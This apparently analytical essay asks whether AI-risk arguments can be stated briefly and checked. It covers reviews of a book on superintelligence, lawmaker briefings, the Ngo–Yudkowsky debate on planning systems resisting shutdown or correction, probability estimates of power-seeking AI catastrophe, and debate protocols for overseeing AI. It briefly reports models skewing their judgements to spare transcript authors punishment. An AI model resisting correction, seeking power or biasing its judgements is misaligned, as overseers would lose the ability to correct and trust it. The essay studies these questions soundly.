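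Dai ends the sequel by suggesting that it might work better to persuade decision-makers that important problems illegible to them probably exist, and that considering only the problems they can see is therefore risky. The idea came from a discussion with another reader, Will Petillo. It can be stated in one sentence and is probably true, and it is a reason for caution before deploying a powerful system. But it can't help a grantmaker choose between obscure research proposals, because it supports all of them equally, including the bad ones.

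### Analogies, and a book that relies on them

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good test of premise 2, because few people have had more practice explaining the book's view than Yudkowsky and Soares. The title states nearly the whole conclusion, which is that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

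Much of the support takes the form of parables, which *IABIED Book Review* retells. In one, intelligent birds care about having a prime number of stones in their nests, as naturally as people care about murder. In another, two aliens guess what evolution will make humans want. One expects humans to care only about survival and reproduction. The other expects them to want things that have tended to accompany survival and reproduction, like tasty food and sex, and to keep wanting them after inventing sucralose and contraception. The second alien is right, which illustrates that training for one thing can produce a creature that wants another.

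The evolution story conveys the concept well, but it does not show that AI training resembles evolution. A reader may object that nobody supervised evolution, whereas developers choose the training data and can retrain a model that goes wrong. This is an objection to the analogy, and it may be the "wrong objection" that premise 2 warns about. However, it is similar to what Garriga-Alonso, who does not need analogies, said to Hubinger. An explainer therefore cannot dismiss an objection just because an analogy prompted it.

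*IABIED Book Review* says the book should have included real examples, such as the agent that kept running to the coin's old spot. That experiment can be described as briefly as a parable, and nobody can reply that AI training is different, because the experiment was AI training. It shows that such failures happen, but not how often or how badly. The argument has the same gap here, because premise 2 is about analogies, and an equally brief real example would have worked better.

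Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came away with very different impressions. One reviewer had been missing "a simple and clear argument" for Yudkowsky's view and mostly got it from the book (*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*). Another hoped to learn how modern AI systems work and why they might be dangerous, but found "a completely abstract argument" (*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). *Book Review*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, objected that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The newsletter later reposted the review with some evidence against its own doubts, from an Anthropic experiment in which models judged transcripts. When the models were told that a negative judgement would get a transcript's author punished, they judged about 74% of transcripts positively. When they were told that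 a positive judgement would bring the punishment, the figure fell to 3%.

The critics who already knew the long version are more informative. Collier had read the older writings behind the book and considers their argument cogent and consistent, though she disagrees with it. She found the book less coherent. Its introduction gives only two sentences to fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go rapidly from subhuman to superhuman at most intellectual tasks. In her view, the rest of the argument fails without fast takeoff, because if progress is gradual, developers can learn from weaker systems and will get more than one try. She advises newcomers to skip the book and read the old blog posts. The shorter version did lose some of the argument's support, as premise 2 predicts, but Collier had read the full version and still rejected its conclusion.

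Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. In a later exchange, Collier conceded that she had worded the point too strongly but still held that the book's story requires a radical discontinuity between the first human-level AI and earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Collier, a well-read critic, thus disagree about which premises the argument has. One of them must be mistaken, but the book spends two sentences on the matter, so other readers have little help in working out which one.

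In *I enjoyed most of IABED*, Buck Shlegeris called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. He was not persuaded of the book's thesis, because it leaves out counterarguments he thinks crucial. The philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the risk between 1% and 10%, had looked forward to reading the strongest version of the case but found the arguments "worse than I expected". In the same discussion, Shlegeris said that the book emphasised a claim of overwhelming likelihood when much weaker claims would settle most practical decisions.

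These verdicts make sense if the length an argument needs depends on the strength of its conclusion. Showing that misaligned AI is a serious risk only requires describing a plausible way for things to go wrong, while showing that everyone will almost certainly die requires answering every plausible way for things to go right, and informed people keep thinking of more. The basic case therefore fits in a few chapters, but the case for near-certainty may need far more room. That would also explain why people who accept the basic case so often reject the title.

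Short statements can mislead experts too. MacAskill's review of the book was brief, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI published a long reply that took him to be more or less telling governments not to intervene. In fact, MacAskill wants society to have the option of slowing AI development, and he denies that he opposes government monitoring of computing power. Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident and had lacked context, though he still expected most readers to take the review much as he had. Shlegeris thought that the text alone ruled out Bensinger's reading. Bensinger had all the prerequisites for understanding the review, so inferential distance did not cause his mistake. He misread the review because he expected MacAskill to be complacent.

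A fixed, reasonably short text is useful to critics as well as newcomers. A view that exists only as twenty years of posts is hard to refute, partly because nobody can say which version counts. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* responds to critics who say the company's work will destroy the world. The company found "no standard argument to respond to", so it chose the book as the closest thing to a canonical case.

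### Forty-five minutes with a legislator

Premise 3 is true of parliaments. According to García Martínez, members of the House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency matters, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff. Her briefings lasted 45 minutes. Her sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), reports more than 150 meetings up to February 2026, of which 140 were first briefings, so most members had a single session.

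She took the problem of inferential distance seriously. Her 2025 account quotes Yudkowsky's essay on the subject and advises briefers to avoid jargon and explain how AI systems work before mentioning scheming. It also warns that analogies with bridges, drugs and aircraft are easy to grasp but can divert the conversation to those subjects and use up the available time.

One of the short statements she recommends is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers do not write a system's abilities line by line and even experts understand little of what training produces. Legislators find this memorable. Yudkowsky and Soares use nearly the same phrase to argue that AIs will end up with alien values, and Collier objects to that use. She points out that Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to craft AIs by hand, so the phrase can hardly be his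 real reason. A slogan can thus be a good way to teach a prerequisite and still be poor support for the conclusion.

García Martínez found that if she said AI posed an extinction risk, people naturally asked "How so?", and that she lacked the standing to answer convincingly. So she began the briefings by showing the member the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads called the risk of extinction a global priority. She let the member read down the list of names before she explained the risk.

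By May 2025, one in three of the members she met had publicly backed ControlAI's campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026 and reports that about 48.5% of members who were not yet supporters signed after a meeting. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. ControlAI has also used the method abroad. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives a total of 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026.

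García Martínez treats a public stance as a sign that a member understands the issue, but the statement's wording makes that doubtful. It opens with what laureates, scientists and company heads have said, adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A member could sign it in good conscience because of the names, without hearing why an AI might resist being switched off. She also reports that recruitment sped up after the first 40 or 50 supporters, once members saw trusted colleagues joining, though a colleague's signature adds no argument. Such deference may be sensible for someone with 45 minutes to spare, but it means we cannot tell from the signatures whether a short explanation got the reasoning across. We would learn more by asking a sample of signatories, a month later, to explain in their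 own words why the experts are worried.

Premise 3 is much weaker for other evaluators. A grantmaker with a million pounds to award can spend weeks on a proposal, and a colleague at the same laboratory may have years to consider a view. These evaluators are also the most likely to know the concepts already, so premises 1 and 3 tend to fail together. The argument is therefore strongest for legislators and weakest for fellow specialists, and a researcher who tells a fellow specialist that a view cannot be stated briefly needs a different argument for that claim.

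## A recorded case: Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, a fellow specialist, that he did not know how to convey the source of his view. MIRI later published the exchange. Ngo was a former research engineer at DeepMind who had written a long report on AI risk and designed a course about it. By early 2022 he was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. He gave the conversation many hours and at one point offered to stop objecting and just learn, so a lack of time or goodwill does not explain Yudkowsky's difficulty in conveying his view.

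### The claim

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first two sessions on 5 and 8 September by text chat on Discord, with Soares moderating. Ngo hoped that AI systems would become much better than people at research, including alignment research, before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because he expected any system that could carry out a very demanding plan to have a dangerous structure, which he called consequentialism.

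"Consequentialism" normally means a theory in ethics, but Yudkowsky uses it for choosing actions by their expected results, as the coffee robot does when it searches through its plans. A cat does this to a modest degree. It catches mice in both kitchens and barns, so something about it must steer different starting points towards the same result. Yudkowsky compared AI to a system that learns to drive red cars and can then drive blue ones without being trained to, because the skill is nearly the same. Similarly, he expected a system that became good enough at hard scientific work to be good at outmanoeuvring people.

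After the second session Soares restated the argument, roughly like this:

1. A plan that brings about one particular outcome, whatever gets in the way, must include ways of getting back on course.
2. Its parts must also work together, like the light in a laser. A clumsy plan, whose parts undo each other, will fail.
3. None of this settles which outcome the plan is for.
4. People who switch the system off or give it a new aim are pushing the plan off course, so a plan that is good at getting back on course will tend to resist them too.

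Yudkowsky called the laser a good analogy and kept insisting on the words "by default". He thought someone who understood minds well enough could build a planner that accepts correction, just as they could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. But he did not expect anyone to learn how in time.

The outline is short, but it was hard to convey why anyone should be confident that real AI systems will fit it. Ngo largely accepted the argument for systems far beyond human ability, but doubted that it applied to the first ones to beat people at research. He suggested that training might produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that if a system designing molecular machines spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, that would be lethal.

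### Homework exercises

Yudkowsky had warned on 5 September that people might need exercises before they could see one structure in many places, and said he had not worked out which ones. On 8 September he compared the problem to arithmetic. Some children see that 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 and realise that the order never matters, while others need to see it with apples and then again with money. He remembered being young enough to add 3 to 5 by counting "5, 6, 7" and to think that some clever method might really get him to 7. He thought adults who believed they had invented a powerful planner that was not consequentialist were making the same mistake. He himself had understood the idea only with a third example, a time-travel story he was writing, after thinking about evolution and human intelligence.

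When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 14 September, Ngo asked what a human's utility function assigns numbers to. A utility function gives a number to each option an agent chooses between, with higher numbers for the options it prefers. Yudkowsky replied that to have the concept as he had it, Ngo would need to do homework exercises that Yudkowsky didn't "know how to prescribe". Later in the session he said that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge "feels doomed". Much of it came from having used deep generalisations successfully, which he thought the people he usually argued with had no experience of doing.

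Yudkowsky was appealing to missing context, and he was unusually candid in admitting that he could not supply it. But students in a physics course can check their exercises against the answers at the back of the book and see whether they have learned what the teacher meant. Ngo had no answers and no list of exercises, only Yudkowsky's suggestion that he take an agent whose choices seem to violate expected utility and work out how to pump money from it. Yudkowsky recommended doing this a few dozen times, though even one attempt is instructive.

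### The money pump

Suppose Ana prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear, and a pear to an apple. She will always pay $1 to swap a fruit for one she prefers, and she starts with an apple and $10. A trader offers her a pear for the apple and $1, then an orange for the pear and $1, then an apple for the orange and $1. She accepts each time and ends up with her original apple and $7. After two more rounds she has an apple and $1.

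If *u* is the number that a utility function gives each fruit, Ana's preferences require

*u*(apple) > *u*(orange) > *u*(pear) > *u*(apple),

which would make *u*(apple) greater than itself. No utility function over fruit can describe her, and a trader who notices can take her money.

A similar exercise brings in probability. A man pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. He loses 20 cents whatever the weather. To avoid such a loss, he must be willing to pay no more than $1 in total for the two tickets. Mathematicians have built on exercises like these to prove what Yudkowsky calls coherence theorems. With some further assumptions, these theorems show that an agent who avoids such losses must choose as if it calculated expected utility, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

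Ana loses money only if she pays at every step without noticing the circle, meets a trader who exploits it, and cares only about what she is holding at the end. Ngo's question bears on the last condition. If Ana enjoys swapping fruit, she has paid $3 for three pleasant trades and nobody has cheated her. A utility function over whole sequences of events describes her well. Such a function can describe any behaviour, by giving 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else.

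Yudkowsky came closest to an answer when he spoke of attaching weights to "paths through time". He seems to have meant paths that an agent values for where they end, which is a further assumption. Ngo's question was a good one, because the money pump rules out nothing until someone settles what the agent cares about.

Getting from the pump to the claim about AI takes several more steps:

1. Training on difficult tasks removes most of the ways in which a system's actions undo each other. Yudkowsky argued for this directly. His example was someone who pays five apples for a thing on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then swaps oranges for apples one for one. Training that punishes the loss will make the trades consistent.
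2. The resulting consistency extends beyond the training tasks, and it concerns results in the outside world.
3. The results that the system favours differ from the ones its developers intended.
4. The system resists correction for the reasons that instrumental convergence gives.
5. All this happens before less coherent systems can do enough useful work to make the world safe.

The pump gives some support to the first step, because it shows why inconsistency is costly, but none to the other four. Ngo's doubts were mostly about the second and the fifth. Repeating the exercise thirty times would therefore teach a prerequisite but leave most of the premises unsupported.

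### Ngo asks for predictions

Ngo then argued that deep theories tend to explain things in unexpected places, so if expected utility was as deep as Yudkowsky thought, it should have made some successful predictions that nobody had already made for other reasons. Yudkowsky offered familiar facts, such as that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way round a rule that stops them making it. He said the theory's deep predictions mostly coincided with shallow ones that people had made long before. He thought evolutionary psychology had the same problem. It predicts that people will enjoy sex, and critics dismiss this as common sense, although living things might just as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills.

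Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that advance predictions are about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky thought this standard could not be met, because the world offers two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and we have already seen what both do. He argued that people who refuse to reason from these examples end up relying on unstated theories of their own. In his analogy, someone lost in a forest without a map still tries to work out which way is north, but with less confidence than someone who has a map.

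He also asked whether Ngo had demanded advance predictions from an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which argued that AI would rise more gradually. The complaint was fair, because an evaluator who demands predictions from only one side will favour the other, but it did not supply the missing prediction.

The argument continued in the comments once the transcript was public. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating probability theory as if it were Newton's theory of gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune. He said we don't judge mathematical tools by discoveries like that. People would have asked Newton how he knew that the planets moved as his equations described, not whether he could prove that calculus was powerful. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense at all, since Yudkowsky had it in his head and he did not. For him, hearing from Yudkowsky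 that something followed from consequentialism was much like hearing from the financier George Soros that something followed from "reflexivity", Soros's own theory. He would have preferred a full explanation, but without one, impressive predictions would help him tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

Yudkowsky was right about calculus, but the comparison gives his argument little support. Anyone can learn calculus from a textbook, and Newton could calculate an orbit and compare it with the sky. Yudkowsky wanted Ngo to ask how we know that a real thing resembles the abstraction. That question is empirical when the real thing is a future AI system, and Yudkowsky answered it with the everyday facts that Ngo had already found too easy.

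In a later session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached human generality. "Not especially that come to mind", Yudkowsky answered, adding that he could not usually know such things from his model. But he also made a claim that an outsider could test. He said that people who learn specifics about how intelligence works often find afterwards that any such knowledge would have moved them in the same predictable direction.

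Ngo reported moving the other way. He had once thought that the rapid rise of humans made a rapid rise of AI likely, but became less convinced after looking into the role of culture. He had also found that the neural networks of the time could not easily use extra computing power while running. Yudkowsky guessed that someone would invent networks that could. He seems to have been right about that detail, since current reasoning models do better when they compute for longer.

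### Wentworth's bacteria

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wrote in the comments that he recognised what Yudkowsky was describing and relied on it heavily, but also knew no quick way to make others see it. Unlike Yudkowsky, he then produced some predictions.

Bacteria can often turn one chemical, A, into another, B, and back again. If both conversions use up energy, a cell that ran them at the same time would be in Ana's position. Wentworth predicted that one can assign a value to energy and to every chemical in a cell, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose A is worth 5, B is worth 3 and each conversion uses energy worth 1. Turning B into A takes ingredients worth 4 and yields 5, so it can run. Turning A into B takes 6 and yields 3, so the cell should suppress it. Wentworth also made a sketchier prediction that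 the value of reserves such as fat should be a weighted average, with consistent weights, of what they would be worth in the various futures the organism might face.

Yudkowsky had seen no data on either prediction. He expected exceptions, but thought each would prove useful to the cell. If biologists looked and found no use, that would count heavily against the theory. Ngo welcomed this and thought that collecting more such examples was among the most promising ways to narrow the gap.

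The predictions help with Ngo's narrower worry, because a biologist could not work out which reactions to measure from a mere metaphor. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because anyone who believes in natural selection already expects cells not to waste energy, and Wentworth called the predictions trivial for people who understand the theory deeply. He also distinguished utility from consequentialism. Although he says he sees the idea, he knew of no good mathematical formulation of what he thought Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism, which made it hard to check that two people meant the same thing by it.

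### Shah's summary

An outsider who can restate a view in a form its holder accepts has probably understood it. Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research in the Alignment Newsletter, tried something like this in November 2021, when he drafted a summary of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky and asked both men to check it. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* reprints the draft with their replies.

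Shah summarized Yudkowsky's side in four points. First, developers will keep improving AI until it either destroys the world or helps someone prevent that. Second, either outcome requires plans with a very large impact, and making such plans requires consequentialist reasoning. Third, training selects for systems that can make these plans but doesn't determine their goals, and most goals give a system reason to seek survival and power. Fourth, none of the remedies people have suggested seems to prevent this.

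| Shah's draft | Yudkowsky's correction |
|---|---|
| This is his "main argument" | It is what he told Ngo, in answer to Ngo's questions |
| Expect catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the goals | Expect catastrophe by default; he would not rule out other kinds of solution |
| Narrow AI that does alignment research better than people is plausible but unlikely to work | It is not plausible, because work that powerful is dangerous however a system does it |
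| An AI that only states plans might be a small improvement | It is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world |

The first two corrections are about emphasis and scope, and the other two are about substance. In both of the latter, Shah had attributed some of the danger to the kind of system that does the work, whereas Yudkowsky attributed it to the work itself. On the third correction, Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky had himself called something similar one of the "more plausible" miracles available, but Shah had missed how little praise that was.

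Yudkowsky did not correct most of the four points. That doesn't prove he agreed with them, but he objected to the word "main", so he would probably have objected to a badly wrong premise. Ngo also corrected the summary of his own side, objecting to the term "narrow AI" and rejecting a claim that Shah had attributed to him, that such systems could save the world but could not destroy it. Ngo had never said that people needed to do homework to understand his view, yet the summary of it needed about as much correction as the summary of Yudkowsky's. The corrections are therefore poor evidence that Yudkowsky's view is especially hard to restate. Shah understood Yudkowsky's view and shared the worry about consequentialist reasoning, but he remained more optimistic, partly because he expected AI to improve gradually.

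Yudkowsky, however, did not paraphrase Ngo's position in return. On 5 September he had doubted that he could summarise it without turning it into a straw man. On 14 September Soares suggested that each man paraphrase the other, and Yudkowsky said this would be harder than usual because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. We therefore don't know whether he could have stated Ngo's view in a form Ngo accepted. This matters because a person who tells others that they lack context may also be missing context that they have.

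### What an evaluator could conclude

Yudkowsky's talk of homework, like other appeals to missing context, has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because he would be about as likely to say it whether or not his idea was sound. If the idea were only an evocative metaphor that had come to feel like knowledge through long use, he would have struggled just as sincerely to explain it, and some readers would still have felt that it clicked.

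Other parts of the record are more informative, because Ngo's questions led Yudkowsky to say which things the concept applies to. Yudkowsky applied consequentialism to a whole cat but hardly to its visual cortex. He thought that GPT-3, a language model of the time, worked by shallow memorised patterns, and that a superhuman theorem prover might be possible without the dangerous structure. He thought a machine that wrote plans only for imaginary situations would be somewhat safer but still dangerous, since someone could feed it the real situation. These answers are consistent with each other, which suggests that he had a definite idea in mind.

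When Ngo asked why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist, Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water", because any plan that works leads to some outcome. On that reading, such plans are consequentialist by definition, and we learn nothing about whether a system that makes them will resist being switched off. To conclude that it will, Yudkowsky has to add a claim, which Ngo doubted, about how strong and general a search must be before it becomes dangerous.

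Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator starts at even odds that the argument is sound, and that coherent answers are twice as likely if it is sound as if it is weak. Suppose also that the lack of a striking advance prediction has a probability of 60% if the argument is sound and 90% if it is weak, a ratio of 2/3. If the two observations are independent, the odds become 2 × 2/3, or 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%. Other people will choose different figures, but it is hard to see how these transcripts alone could justify a firm verdict either way.

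Yudkowsky later defended the conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2022, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Ngo, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, whether the debate had changed his mind. Ngo said that he had underestimated how far Yudkowsky's position rested on a few deep abstractions that fitted together. He also said that they agreed more than readers might think. He accepted that as systems become far more intelligent, it gets very hard to stop them from applying their planning to people, but he still doubted whether this also holds for systems only somewhat better than humans. Six months after the debate, he could not say whether he had failed to understand why Yudkowsky thought so or Yudkowsky trusted the abstraction too much.

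Ngo was more definite about utility functions. He, Shah and several others had tried hard to work out what specific argument Yudkowsky was making about them, and had "basically failed". Ngo no longer thought there was a precise technical argument to find, given the current knowledge of utility theory. He thought utility functions pointed towards a later theory of intelligence and agency that nobody could yet state, much as scientists have intuitions about a subject before they have a theory of it. If that is right, Yudkowsky may have had a real insight, but no set of exercises could have taught Ngo the theory in 2021, because nobody had worked it out.

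## How length affects whether an argument is right and whether it can be checked

Getting from the money pump to dangerous AI takes five further steps, and any of them could be wrong. A sceptical evaluator might trust such an argument less because of its length, before studying any of the steps. Whether that is fair depends on what makes the argument long.

### Premises, lines of support and prerequisites

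Suppose a conclusion follows only if all of *n* premises are true, and the premises are independent, so that learning whether one is true tells us nothing about the others. The probability that they are all true is then the product

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If an argument depends on ten independent premises that are each 90% likely, the probability that all of them are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A reader can find every premise convincing and still have to conclude that the argument probably fails.

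Premises are rarely independent, so the probability that they are all true is usually found by multiplying each one's probability *given that all the earlier ones are true*. For example, a day trip by ferry needs a calm sea in the morning and again in the evening. If each is 70% likely, treating them as independent gives 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. But if a calm morning makes a calm evening 90% likely, the correct figure is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

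The product is only the probability that this argument works, and the conclusion may be true for some other reason. If the conclusion of the ten-premise argument has a 20% chance of being true even when a premise fails, its overall probability is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2, or about 48%.

Some arguments are long because they offer several independent lines of support. If any one of three lines would establish the conclusion, and each is 60% likely to hold, the argument fails only if all three lines fail. The chance that at least one holds is therefore 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A fourth line would lengthen the argument and raise that chance.

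This arithmetic is easy to abuse too. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a writer can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. If the three lines above were really 30% likely each, the total would be 66%. If all three rest on one assumption that is 70% likely, their combined probability cannot exceed 70%, however many more lines the writer adds that rest on it.

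It can also be hard to tell a line of support from a premise. The evolution story supports the claim that training produces goals nobody intended, and the coffee robot supports the claim that a system with such goals will resist being switched off. The case for danger needs both claims, so their probabilities multiply, even though the two examples look like separate reasons to expect dangerous AI.

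Prerequisites do not enter into these products. For example, the algebra behind the number field sieve does not make it any less certain that 7 × 13 is 91. A large inferential distance is therefore not by itself a reason to think a conclusion improbable. It is a reason for evaluators to trust their verdict less, whether favourable or unfavourable, because they may have misunderstood one of the concepts.

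### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known attempt to apply the product rule to AI risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and first circulated it in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise of his argument a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

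| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
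| This scales up until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%, but adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises it to 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high inputs, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood, and he later raised that estimate to more than 10%.

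In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned. He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number much too low, and his own figures came to more than 77%. Thorstad reviewed the same report and arrived at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Splitting the question into six premises did not bring their estimates together, but it lets a reader see which premises they disagree about.

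In a 2022 essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares argued that it is the good outcome that requires several things to go right, including a solution to the technical problem and a laboratory organised well enough to use it. If there were three such conditions at 60% each, the chance of survival would be about 22%. A writer can make either outcome look unlikely by describing it as a chain of conditions, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. If an evaluator works through both chains for the same catastrophe and the same dates, and gets 5% for disaster and 22% for survival, at least one of the estimates is wrong. This test takes an hour and needs no special background.

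### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky criticizes estimates like Carlsmith's for what he named the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages that must all happen before some outcome, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. The article *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the election forecaster Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets implied 75%. A candidate who passes four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, but Silver's figures for the last two didn't account for that. The article grants that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable.

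Failing to update in this way is the first of three errors in Yudkowsky's account, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). The second is that people avoid assigning probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so every extra stage lowers the product. The third is that they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

Carlsmith avoided the first error, at least formally, by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. He dealt with the third by limiting the 5% to catastrophes that centre on misaligned power-seeking, which excludes others, such as AI that gives power to the wrong people. The second error is harder to rule out. One test is to merge some premises and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith restated his case with three premises and again got about 5%, but admitted that this did little to remove the bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original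 six.

The number of stages in an argument depends partly on how it is presented. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument as Carlsmith, but its claims do not match his premises one for one. For example, it lists as a separate precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training. Adding a stage like this need not lower the overall probability, because anyone who adds it should also raise the conditional probability of whatever depends on it.

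The main objection to the idea of a multiple-stage fallacy is that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. If the answer is wrong, one of the inputs is wrong, and a critic ought to say which. The label "multiple-stage fallacy" lets people dismiss an estimate without identifying the wrong input, much as the appeal to missing context does. People also make the opposite mistake. Tim van Gelder's *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses reports that people fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events in a chain, which leaves them too confident in long arguments. He suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain this, presumably because stages in ordinary life are seldom independent.

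### Checking a sample of the steps

An evaluator who has no time for the whole of a long argument can check part of it. Take an argument with 40 steps, from which she picks 10 at random. If one step is flawed, the chance that it is in her sample is 10 in 40, or 25%. If eight steps are flawed, her sample misses all of them with probability

32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × … × 23/31 ≈ 0.08,

so she catches at least one about 92% of the time.

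A sample with no flaws is therefore about 13 times as likely to come from a sound argument as from one with eight flawed steps, but only 4/3 times as likely as from one with a single flawed step. Starting from even odds in each comparison, she would be 93% confident that the argument is not a careless one with eight flaws, but only 57% confident that it does not contain one well-hidden mistake.

This makes sampling useful for checking most reasoning by people who have long avoided criticism, since they have probably made more than one error. It is much less useful for checking an argument that careful people have refined for years, because any remaining flaw is likely to be the only one. A single flaw can defeat an argument that depends on a chain of premises, but in an argument with three separate lines of support, it removes only one of them.

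The calculation also assumes that she recognises every flaw she looks at. If she notices only half of them, the figures fall from 25% to 12.5% and from 92% to 67%. An evaluator who lacks the background may well notice fewer than half. Human reviewers face this problem in any spot check.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Researchers who study AI debate have described a more troubling version of the lone flaw. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who could not solve the problem alone. Researchers hope the judge will only need to follow the point on which the debaters finally disagree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this shortcut matters because a version of an AI's reasoning that a human could check in full may be too long to write out. The debaters therefore split the question into smaller ones and follow a single branch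 until they reach a piece small enough for the judge to assess.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported on trials of this method in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They found several problems and changed the rules to fix them, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution to this, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem, and thought it might be an important limit on debate.

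Suppose Dana claims that a certain twelve-digit number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. If it were not prime, some number between 2 and 1,000,000 would divide it. She splits that range into 1,000 blocks of roughly 1,000 numbers and claims, for each block, that nothing in it divides her number. The judge has time to check only one block.

Dana's opponent knows she is wrong because her number failed a test for being prime, but the test doesn't reveal what divides the number. For any prime *p* above 2, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Her opponent therefore knows that at least one of her 1,000 claims is false, but not which one. If there is only one, a random challenge has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it. Questioning Dana doesn't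 help, since she may not know where the flaw is either. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because if the number were prime, an honest debater could give exactly the same argument in 1,000 parts.

In this example the opponent can solve the problem by teaching the judge the remainder test. The problem is serious when he can't pass on his knowledge quickly, as with a trained intuition or a body of theory, because inferential distance then gives the flawed argument an advantage. An expert who says "I can't point to the mistake, but this is wrong" may be right or may be bluffing, and the judge can't tell which from the remark alone.

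### Prover and estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one and bets that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach one a human can judge. The prover gains if the estimates are wrong in a direction it can predict.

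If Dana is the prover, the estimator can give each of her blocks a 99.9% chance of being free of divisors. Dana doesn't know which block is bad, so she can't expect to win any bet. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives her whole claim a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being true, so she has not established it. The general proof similarly shows that a good enough estimator can keep the prover's expected gain in each round below a small number, δ, and then adds up these bounds over all the rounds.

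The guarantee assumes that human judgements of the smallest pieces are reliable, that the estimator has enough computing power to keep up with the prover, and that training brings both systems close to their best strategies. The most restrictive assumption is that a true claim has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the estimates of its parts are slightly off. Dana's argument is very unstable. If the estimate for each block is 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the product rises from 37% to 90%, and no practical amount of checking could tell 99.9% from 99.99%. An argument that most of 1,000 parcels arrived intact, when about 900 did, is stable because small errors about each parcel don't change the conclusion.

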